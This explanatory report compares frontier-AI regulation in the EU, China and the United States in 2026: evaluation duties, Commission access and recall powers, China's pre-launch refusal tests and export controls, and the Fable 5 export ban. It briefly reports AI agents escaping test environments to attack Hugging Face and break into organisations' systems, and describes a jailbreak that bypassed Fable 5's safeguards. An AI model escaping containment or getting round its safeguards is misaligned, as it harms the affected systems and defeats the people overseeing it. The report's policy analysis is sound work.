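The Act requires the representative that a non-European provider appoints to keep a copy of the technical documentation for ten years. The Code extends the same period to every signatory.

The Code's security commitment ends when a company publishes a model's weights or securely deletes them, so its drafters must have expected some companies to delete weights. A company could have destroyed Larch's March checkpoint in April without breaking any rule, as long as it kept a description of the tests. As under SB 1047, officials could later have read the test results but could not have repeated the tests.

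### Similar models and changed models

In November the company wants to launch Larch Mini, a smaller and cheaper model. The company can skip some of the work under the Code if Mini is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. Larch can serve as the reference because it has been through the full assessment, the AI Office has the report on it, and the company knows it well. A model that was on the market before the Code appeared can also serve as a reference.

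The company compares Mini with Larch separately for each risk. It must not foresee any materially different way for Mini to cause the harm in question. Mini must score no higher than Larch, give or take a negligible margin, on up-to-date lightweight benchmarks. The company must also know of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would raise the risk. If Mini passes on biology but is better than Larch at finding software flaws, the company can skip outside evaluation for biology but not for cyberattacks.

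The rule reserves scarce evaluators' time for models that are actually new. Its weak point is its reliance on benchmarks, because two models with the same score can behave differently when they work for hours on their own. The other conditions are supposed to catch such differences, but they depend on what the company has noticed. Small increases could also add up if each model became the reference for the next.

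The Code requires a new assessment of Larch when the company has reason to think that its original justification no longer holds. The reason could be further training that has changed what the model can do, new tools, more computation per answer, a serious incident or a better test. If the company makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment and update the report before releasing the changed version. A routine update that doesn't affect the model's abilities does not require a new assessment, but connecting the same weights to powerful new tools might. A signatory must normally also update the report for its most capable models every six months.

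In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission said that a company that fine-tunes or otherwise modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. This threshold is close to the one in SB 1047 and, like that one, does not cover modifications that use little computation.

### Documents, access and recall

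*Article 91*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, lets the Commission demand a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. *Article 92* lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, either because the documents were not enough or to investigate a systemic risk. For these evaluations, it can demand access to the model, including its source code.

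*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows that access to include the weights, the servers that run the model and every level of access that the provider's employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators did, so that the provider cannot learn the tests. No state law described earlier gives officials similar powers.

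Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can request that a provider reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". A recall request doesn't require such an evaluation, but like the other requests it must be necessary and appropriate. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office can open a dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can close the matter by making the provider's commitments binding.

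The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, ignores a request for information or a requested measure, or denies access. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in California. The Commission normally has five years to act. Each investigative step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time a case spends in court.

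The meaning of recalling a model is less clear, because the Act defines recall only for AI systems, as measures to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. Withdrawal means keeping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. If Larch is a hosted model, its provider can do both by shutting off access, which would also break any European product built on it. The provider could keep the weights and relaunch later. If it had published the weights, existing copies would keep working, so recalling an open-weight model mostly stops further copying from official sources.

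The Commission therefore needs to act before publication. Under the implementing regulation, it can order interim measures that keep a model off the market in urgent cases, even before it opens formal proceedings. It must identify a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and make a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the Act. But the provider does not have to hand over its model report until launch, so the Commission would have to learn of the danger some other way. The regulation rests on two articles that let the Commission set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for fine proceedings. A company could also argue that a power to block a launch goes beyond such arrangements.

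### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The July 2026 amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI left this part of the Act largely unchanged. They postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission's online edition labels amended passages and shows no changes to the articles on documents, access and recall, or to *Article 53*, which covers technical documentation. Article 53 exempts openly licensed models from some paperwork, except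 those with systemic risk.

The Commission used its new powers within weeks. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU. Another law firm's account gives 29 August, but Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, had already reported the requests on 26 August. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told reporters that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety and about twenty received questions about copyright and training data, as TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the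 recipients. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the safety questions covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release.

The requests followed a series of incidents that summer. In mid-July an agent running on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and Anthropic then disclosed that models under test had broken into three organisations' systems, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). In October the Commission was still reviewing the companies' answers, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). A request does not mean that a company has broken the rules.

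### Signatures, self-assessment and staff

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. X signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing in 2025 that the Code went beyond the Act. Meta must still meet the Act's general duties and prove its compliance some other way, which may well be more work. But the commitment not to proceed when a risk is unacceptable appears only in the Code. The Act requires providers to mitigate systemic risks without naming a level at which they must stop, so a company that doesn't sign has more room to argue that it can proceed.

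The companies that signed mostly assess their own models' risks. Each defines its own risk tiers, chooses its trigger points, hires its evaluators and decides whether the result is acceptable. However, officials see the full reasoning, which they can question and check by testing the model. They would also know if one company's limits were much looser than the others'. This should work reasonably well for hosted models, but a mistake found in the third week after an open-weight release is found too late to recall the weights.

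Officials also need to learn of incidents in time. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Act requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay, but the exclusion for testing might have applied if the models involved had not yet reached the market.

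Staffing is the hardest objection to answer. The AI Office has appointed an Oxford computer scientist, Alessandro Abate, as its lead scientific adviser, and a panel of 60 independent experts supports it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Panel members are advisers rather than employees, though the Commission can appoint them directly to evaluate a model. When it assesses an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months. This rule is sensible, but it shrinks an already small pool of candidates, because people who know frontier models well have often worked for the companies that make them.

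The Commission is building secure test environments so that it does not have to rely on what providers tell it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Few companies are involved, and Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigns for firm enforcement, told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate on the few with the most capable models. Political pressure may be harder to manage. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. Touzet expects the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years, and the sixth month ends in early February 2027.

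## China's tests and filing before public launch

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public in China must first test it and file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The European Union lets a company launch a model and answer officials' questions afterwards. Most of the Chinese tests concern the model's answers and its training data. Few concern weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, the main worries behind the American and European rules.

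### Who has to file

The duty to test and file before public launch comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other government bodies issued in July 2023. The Measures took effect that August and cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They do not cover research or companies' internal use.

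An April 2023 draft would have required a security assessment from every provider of a public service. The final version requires one only from providers of services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", according to the Library of Congress (2023). This broad phrase would presumably cover a general chatbot that discusses the news with the public.

Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cybersecurity 2026* that these providers must file the algorithm with the CAC's central office and the generative service with its provincial office. Once a service is live, the provider must prominently display the model's name and filing number.

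The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes China's filing system as a licensing regime. The time a filing takes supports that description. Officials in Beijing said in February 2026 that they had cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), which is still longer than an office would need just to record paperwork.

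### The numbers in the standard

The Measures do not specify the tests, so providers turn to a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025 and replaced a technical document from February 2024. The "T" marks the standard as recommended, not compulsory, but its introduction presents it as support for filing, so providers have good reason to follow it. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation of the standard by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

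The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

- violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion, harming the national image, or promoting terrorism or pornography (8 risks)
- discrimination (9)
- commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property (5)
- violations of other people's rights, such as defamation or invasion of privacy (7)
- inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical information (2)

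Training data counts as "illegal and unhealthy" if it contains any of the 29 risks in the first four groups. The provider tests both the data and the model's answers.

| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | Not fixed | At most 5% illegal or unhealthy |
| Filtered training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
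| Filtered training data, by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers, by hand | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Answers, by software | 1,000 questions from the same bank | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

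Only the 5% limit on sources and the 90% pass mark for answers are in the main text. The rest come from an appendix of reference methods, so a provider could in principle argue for a different way of testing.

Suppose a company in Chengdu has built a text chatbot called Magpie. It drops one web forum from its training data because 7% of a sample was illegal or unhealthy. After filtering the rest, its staff find 120 bad items in a sample of 4,000, so 97% pass. Software checks a tenth of the data and passes 98.5% of that. The staff then read Magpie's answers to 1,000 questions and reject 60, and software rejects 45 of another 1,000. Magpie has met every pass mark so far, comfortably on its answers but narrowly on its training data.

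The refusal tests come next. Magpie refuses 291 of the 300 questions it should refuse, above the minimum of 285, but it also refuses 24 of the 300 it should answer, and the limit is 15. A model has to meet every requirement for output safety, so Magpie fails. The company fine-tunes it to be less cautious. The new version refuses only 12 of the questions it should answer, but only 282 of those it should refuse, so it fails too. A third version passes, refusing 14 of the questions it should answer and 287 of those it should refuse.

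The two refusal tests are meant to counterbalance each other. The questions a model must answer cover China's political system, beliefs, image, history and "heroic martyrs", along with subjects such as gender and health, so a company cannot pass by training its model to decline all political questions. The model's answers must also pass a test that counts harm to the national image as a violation.

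The pass marks are less strict than they look. A model that wrongly refuses 6% of ordinary questions has a better than one in four chance of passing with a random sample of 300, and the standard does not limit repeat attempts. The 90% pass mark also applies to all 31 risks combined. If the bank has 2,000 questions and 50 of them concern terrorism, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 25 terrorism questions. A model that got all of them wrong would lose 2.5 percentage points, and it can lose ten and still pass.

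### Which version, and what the tests miss

The 90% pass mark applies to the model's direct output, before any other processing, so a company cannot pass by adding a good filter to an unsafe model. The safety has to be in the weights, whereas the American state laws leave open whether it must be. The provider must also screen what users type, but that is a separate duty.

The standard addresses how developers train models more than any of the Western rules described so far. Providers must filter all training data before use and treat safety as one of the main measures of quality during training. They must also regularly check the model for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change its behaviour, and deal with any they find, for example by further fine-tuning. These are duties to modify, in the terms used earlier.

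The standard also requires backups of data and models, and assessors check that the backup files exist. This requirement is closer to a duty to retain weights than anything in SB 1047 or the EU Code, but its purpose is to keep the service running after a failure, and it sets no period for keeping old versions. A company that backed up only its current model would probably comply, and an investigator would have no more access to earlier versions than in California.

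The list of risks does not include help with biological weapons, the discovery of software flaws, or a model that acts against its developer's wishes. Some dangerous requests would still count, and instructions for a bomb would probably fall under violence or content that other laws prohibit. But the tests score the answers of a model trained to refuse, so a Chinese provider can pass without finding out what its model could do if someone removed the refusals. The EU Code requires evaluators to have access to versions with reduced safeguards.

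After an "important" update, which the standard does not define, the provider must assess the model again in-house. In September and October 2026, only one of well over a thousand services changed the information in its filing, so most updates evidently never appear in the register.

### Building on another company's model

The Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), gives a total of 1,245 filed services as of 31 October 2026. Another 955 applications had gone through a simpler registration with the local office, which is all a provider needs if its application directly calls a model that another company has already filed. For example, a travel company that adds a filed chatbot to its app only has to register, but it must show users which model the app uses.

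The notice refers to applications that call a filed model directly, so a company that downloads a model's weights, fine-tunes them and offers the result to the public would seem to need its own filing. If so, China has no equivalent of the computation thresholds that exempt small modifications in the EU and would have exempted them under SB 1047.

The register is growing quickly. At the end of 2025 it held 748 filed services and 435 registered applications, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). These totals do not equal the number of models or companies, since one company can file several services, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out.

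### Official reasons and criticisms

Article 1 of the Measures says they aim to promote the healthy development of generative AI and to protect national security, the public interest and the rights of citizens and organisations (English text in Digital Policy Alert's *China*). The usual argument for acting before launch is that enforcement after release may come too late.

Critics object mainly to what the procedure protects. Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*, a column comparing the Chinese system with United States reviews of unreleased models, argues that it blends safety with industrial strategy and political control. The minimum numbers of test questions support this argument. The bank must contain at least 50 questions for each of the eight "core values" risks and each kind of discrimination, but only 20 each for invasion of privacy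 and danger to a person's health. A provider that follows the procedure honestly could therefore learn more about its model's political output than about its dangers.

Enforcement is also in doubt. Unless another legal ground applies, the standard requires consent from everyone whose personal information is in the training data, a rule that is very hard to meet for data collected from the web. In its introduction, CSET questions whether officials can enforce the stricter measures when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly.

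The work falls hardest on small firms. Besides the samples, a provider following the reference methods needs a library of at least 10,000 banned keywords, updated weekly, and question banks updated monthly. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, which helped draft the standard, can spread these costs over many users, but a start-up cannot. Beijing officials offer companies one-to-one guidance, and the city had 216 filed models by February 2026, when the national total was 796 services, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). The lighter route also helps small firms, but it makes them customers of the large ones. In September and October, 224 applications registered that way and 133 services completed the full filing.

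The standard defines a provider as someone who offers a service through an interface, so a developer that only posts weights for download may not be one. Anyone who hosts the model for the Chinese public has to file, but someone who runs it privately does not. The tests still affect published weights because a model has to pass without filters, which gives developers a reason to train political caution into the weights. If they publish those same weights, foreign users get the caution too.

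### Sending models abroad

The filing rules protect the public inside China. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries also proposed export controls, which would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The consultation closed on 15 November. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the change as a proposal.

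Under the draft, a company would need a licence to export the core technology of a model that took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least 2 trillion weights, or ranks in the world's top ten for certain capabilities, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the controlled technology includes "key checkpoints" as well as weights. SB 1047 and the EU Code do not single out checkpoints in this way. The Chinese draft restricts the transfer of checkpoints but does not require anyone to keep them.

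No released Chinese model had reached 10^26 operations by late October, and the largest runs had used about a fifth of that. Four models had more than 2 trillion weights, among them Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. The size test therefore matters most for now, though ChinaTalk notes that a company could avoid it by building a slightly smaller model. The ranking test is harder to predict, because the draft does not name a ranking body and a high rank on one narrow measure might be enough.

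The consequences depend on how the model goes abroad.

| Route | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Foreign customers use a model through an API, app or website | Outside the controls |
| A lightweight version runs on the user's device | Outside the controls |
| The company runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Export, but an automatic licence may be available |
| A foreign customer receives the weights to run itself | Export, licence needed |
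| The company publishes the weights | Automatic licence may be available |
| The weights are already public | Outside the controls |

The draft would ban exports of models trained on what China classes as "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data", a wider category whose leak could endanger national security or the economy. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, explains that these rules could apply even when only the weights leave the country. A model would be exempt from the "important data" restriction if such data made up no more than 0.1% of its training material and the company met several other conditions.

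The commerce ministry says the controls would prevent misuse and keep AI under human control while encouraging open releases, according to *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a report in the state newspaper Global Times. ChinaTalk interprets the controls on frontier models as mainly a way to protect intellectual property. The draft supports that interpretation at least in part, because it offers near-automatic approval for open-weight releases. A government worried chiefly about misuse would probably not do that for the one kind of release it cannot reverse.

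The part already in force, since 16 October, requires companies to register before transferring any of the listed technologies abroad or licensing them for use there. On 22 October, a social media account run by the state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. Registration seems to have caused little delay for those two companies.

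Developers have nevertheless become more cautious. Ding and Anderson reported in November, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, that Alibaba had released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive cyber abilities of new models. The draft may not be why Alibaba withheld the weights. The company could also earn more by keeping its best model private, and an open release might have qualified for an automatic licence. The draft is a better explanation for the reduced cyber abilities, because it would ban exports of AI that generates malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, and automatic licences are for restricted technologies, not banned ones.

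## United States government reviews of unreleased models in 2026

The main American test for AI models is classified, and no federal law requires developers to take it. Chinese companies, by contrast, can look up the pass marks their chatbots must meet. The Trump administration reviewed unreleased models in 2026 under arrangements it called voluntary. In June, however, it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two models already on sale, and OpenAI held back another model at the administration's request.

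### The testing agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, evaluates AI models for the government. It announced testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026.

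The agreements let CAISI test models before and after public release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, including some on advanced models that were still unreleased.

Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards, like the helpful-only version in Anthropic's system card. These show what a model can do, but to test the safeguards, CAISI also needs the version that customers will use.

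Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings. NIST expects the agreements to lead to information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements". Its announcement mentions no power to delay or stop a release, so CAISI could respond to an alarming result only by raising it with the developer and other agencies.

### The executive order of 2 June

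The White House prepared an executive order after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, because the model was unusually good at finding flaws in software. According to the lobbying firm BGR's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but backed out hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, raised concerns. CBS News reported Trump's explanation that the United States was leading China and he did not want to "get in the way of that lead".

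He signed a scaled-back version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. The official text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up the following arrangement:

1. Agencies build a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American signals intelligence, decides the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
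2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on meets the threshold.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Under the order, the 30-day period of government access ends when the first partners get the model, though news reports usually describe it as ending at release. A developer that wanted the security teams of banks and power companies to have a model on 1 October could give the government access on 1 September, and the public might not get it until November. The purpose is to give defenders a head start, because a model that finds unknown software flaws helps whoever has it first. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that should get access to such tools.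 It also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches.

The order's threshold depends on a model's score on a benchmark of cyberattack ability, not on the computation used to train it. A model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would not be covered. Because the benchmark is classified, a developer has to ask whether its model is covered.

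Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This only prevents officials from citing the section as the source of such a power. Section 5 leaves intact every power that agencies already have under other laws, and nobody can enforce the order in court. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to impose a licence.

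### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two models shared the same weights, as did their 5.1 successors, but only Fable, which had stronger safeguards, went to the public. Before the launch, the US government, CAISI's British counterpart and several private organisations helped to attack Fable's safeguards to find weaknesses. A person close to Anthropic said the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

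At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It prohibited the company from giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality at login, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

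The Commerce Department imposed the ban through an "is informed" letter. The Export Administration Regulations, which govern American exports, allow the department to tell a single company, confidentially and in writing, that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the two provisions cited in the letter. One concerns military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including China and Russia. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The ban was much wider than the military-intelligence rule because it applied to people from every country. Lutnick did not explain which intelligence uses the models might serve.

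It is also unsettled whether giving someone access to a hosted model counts as an export. A company that sends its weights abroad hands over the technology itself, but a foreigner who queries Fable receives only answers. The government might reply that a rival could train its own model on enough of those answers, a practice called distillation. Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and its arguments about free speech and agency power remain unresolved. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

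Lutnick's letter did not describe the security problem. Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), traces it to Amazon researchers who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards and made it identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 were among those that found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smallest.

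The administration said that Amazon had raised concerns about "jailbreaks", techniques for getting round a model's safeguards, and that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Both accounts could be true, because a technique that exposes nothing new at first may still show attackers where to probe further. As of 12 June the government had given Anthropic its evidence only verbally, so most of the public record is the company's defence. Still, the comparison with weaker models is specific, and Amazon or OpenAI could easily have contradicted it.

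The disagreement was about how serious a jailbreak must be to justify taking a model off the market. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that nobody can currently make a model immune to jailbreaks, so recalling a model over a narrow one would stop nearly all launches if the same standard applied to everyone. Anthropic later proposed scoring each jailbreak on four things: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools. The government has not said publicly how it would score a jailbreak.

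On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place and let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an attached list, and to the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Fable 5 stayed under the ban, although it had more safeguards. The government presumably allowed Mythos 5 first because it could check who would be using it.

On 30 June the department lifted the restrictions on both models. Anthropic had accepted three conditions, according to a letter seen by Reuters and described by the German broadcaster DW. It would look for security risks and deal with them, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

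Anthropic also offered the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work with government evaluators, and computing power for their tests. None of these terms set a technical standard, so competitors could learn from the letter how to improve their relations with the Commerce Department, but not how resistant to jailbreaks their models had to be.

Anthropic reported no change to Fable's weights. Instead, it trained a new classifier, a separate and smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to catch the behaviour that Amazon had found. Anthropic wrote that the classifier stops Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. According to Anthropic, the government's testers at CAISI tested both the new safeguards and the old ones, whose weakness had led to the ban, and agreed that they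 were "extraordinarily strong".

### GPT-5.6

While Fable was still offline, two White House bodies, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the National Cyber Director, asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of its next model, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna, to a small group of partners.

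Accounts differ on how OpenAI chose the partners. OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), described them as trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", while Semafor described them as government-approved. If OpenAI only reported the names, it still chose the partners itself. Its announcement does not make clear whether officials could reject any of them.

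As far as OpenAI's announcement shows, the request changed only the customer list. The company had already trained the models to refuse prohibited requests and built classifiers that can pause an answer while a larger model reviews the conversation. It had also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on Nvidia's older A100 chips to search automatically for jailbreaks that would work across many requests. It planned to use feedback from the preview to reduce unnecessary blocks, so any later adjustment may have made the safeguards less restrictive. OpenAI also reported that Sol had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not, on its own, turned them into a complete working attack under the test conditions.

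On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. OpenAI released it to the public the next day, 13 days after the preview began.

| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government action | Licence order, three days after release | Licence order, three days after release | Request, before release |
| Weights | No reported change | No reported change | No reported change |
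| Safeguards around the model | New classifier | No reported change | No reported change at the government's request |
| Customers | Nobody, then the public | Nobody, then listed organisations | Selected partners, then the public |
| Dates | 12 June to 1 July | Offline 12 to 26 June, then gradual return | 26 June to 9 July |

### The unpublished framework

A White House official confirmed in early August that the framework required by the June order was finished, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. On 4 August, officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that those at the meeting agreed to the framework but that the public would not see it for the time being. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI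 models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished.

Public information about the framework comes mainly from people whom officials had briefed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes a review that covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either condition. The model would stay in a high-security environment for up to 30 days, with limits on which employees could use it and a detailed log of who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part.

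The administration encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the public release. The results are then more likely to apply to what customers get, but companies have less time to fix problems. Thirty days would not be enough to fix a problem that required retraining, since pretraining took longer than that even for the much smaller Olmo 3. A company in a hurry would be far more likely to add a filter or limit the customers, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in June.

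The framework excludes open-weight models, for which review before release matters most, and its terms do not restrict them after release. The exemption does little harm as long as open models are clearly weaker than closed ones, since attackers would gain less from them. If an open model came close to the threshold, though, the government would have no agreed way to review it before release.

Many companies with less advanced systems also appear likely to fall outside the framework. Companies that were not invited to the August meeting do not know the framework's contents. A small developer among them can ask the government whether its model is covered, but it cannot plan a launch around the rules without having read them.

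### How voluntary the reviews were

After Axios reported that OpenAI had received a "green light", a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official also said that the June order bars mandatory licensing. The order's text does not authorize mandatory licensing, but it does not prohibit it under other authority. On 12 June, the Commerce Department had told Anthropic in writing to apply for a licence.

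OpenAI's account is harder to reconcile with the denial. The company wrote that it limited the launch at the government's request, and that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, began a public post about the limited launch with "Bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had been planning an open one. OpenAI said it agreed because this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". That reasoning makes sense only if the company thought refusing could delay the release further.

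Anthropic's models came off the market under a legal order, not voluntarily. The company has said it supports a government power to block unsafe releases, provided that Congress creates it and the process is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It objected that the June order met none of those conditions. After the restrictions ended, it continued to coordinate with the government on which additional partners could have Mythos 5.

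Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank and frequent critic of the president, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these events amount to licensing. He sees the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer and believes OpenAI complied two weeks later because of it. The timing and OpenAI's own explanation are both consistent with his view.

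Conner's claim that the administration punishes companies for not complying with its requests is weaker than the rest of the argument, because Anthropic had let the government test Fable before launch. The administration may instead have been punishing Anthropic for refusing, earlier in the year, to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government had also put the company on a national security blacklist. Or officials may have believed that the Amazon report was serious, and Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. In any of these cases, a developer could not conclude that taking part in the reviews would protect its release.

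The White House was right that no rule required companies to submit their models, and companies outside the leading group probably felt little pressure to do so. For the few developers at the frontier, however, it was hard to refuse a request from officials who had shown that they could take a model off the market within hours.

### The case for the reviews and the complaints

The security case for reviewing these models is strong. With fewer safeguards, the model that the public uses as a general assistant is an unusually good tool for breaking into computers. Government evaluators can use classified knowledge that no company has about foreign hackers and weaknesses in American systems. The order gives defenders a head start, but this is useful only if somebody identifies the dangerous models before release. There is also a reason to keep the benchmark secret, because developers would learn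 from a published test what to train for, and attackers might learn what the government fears.

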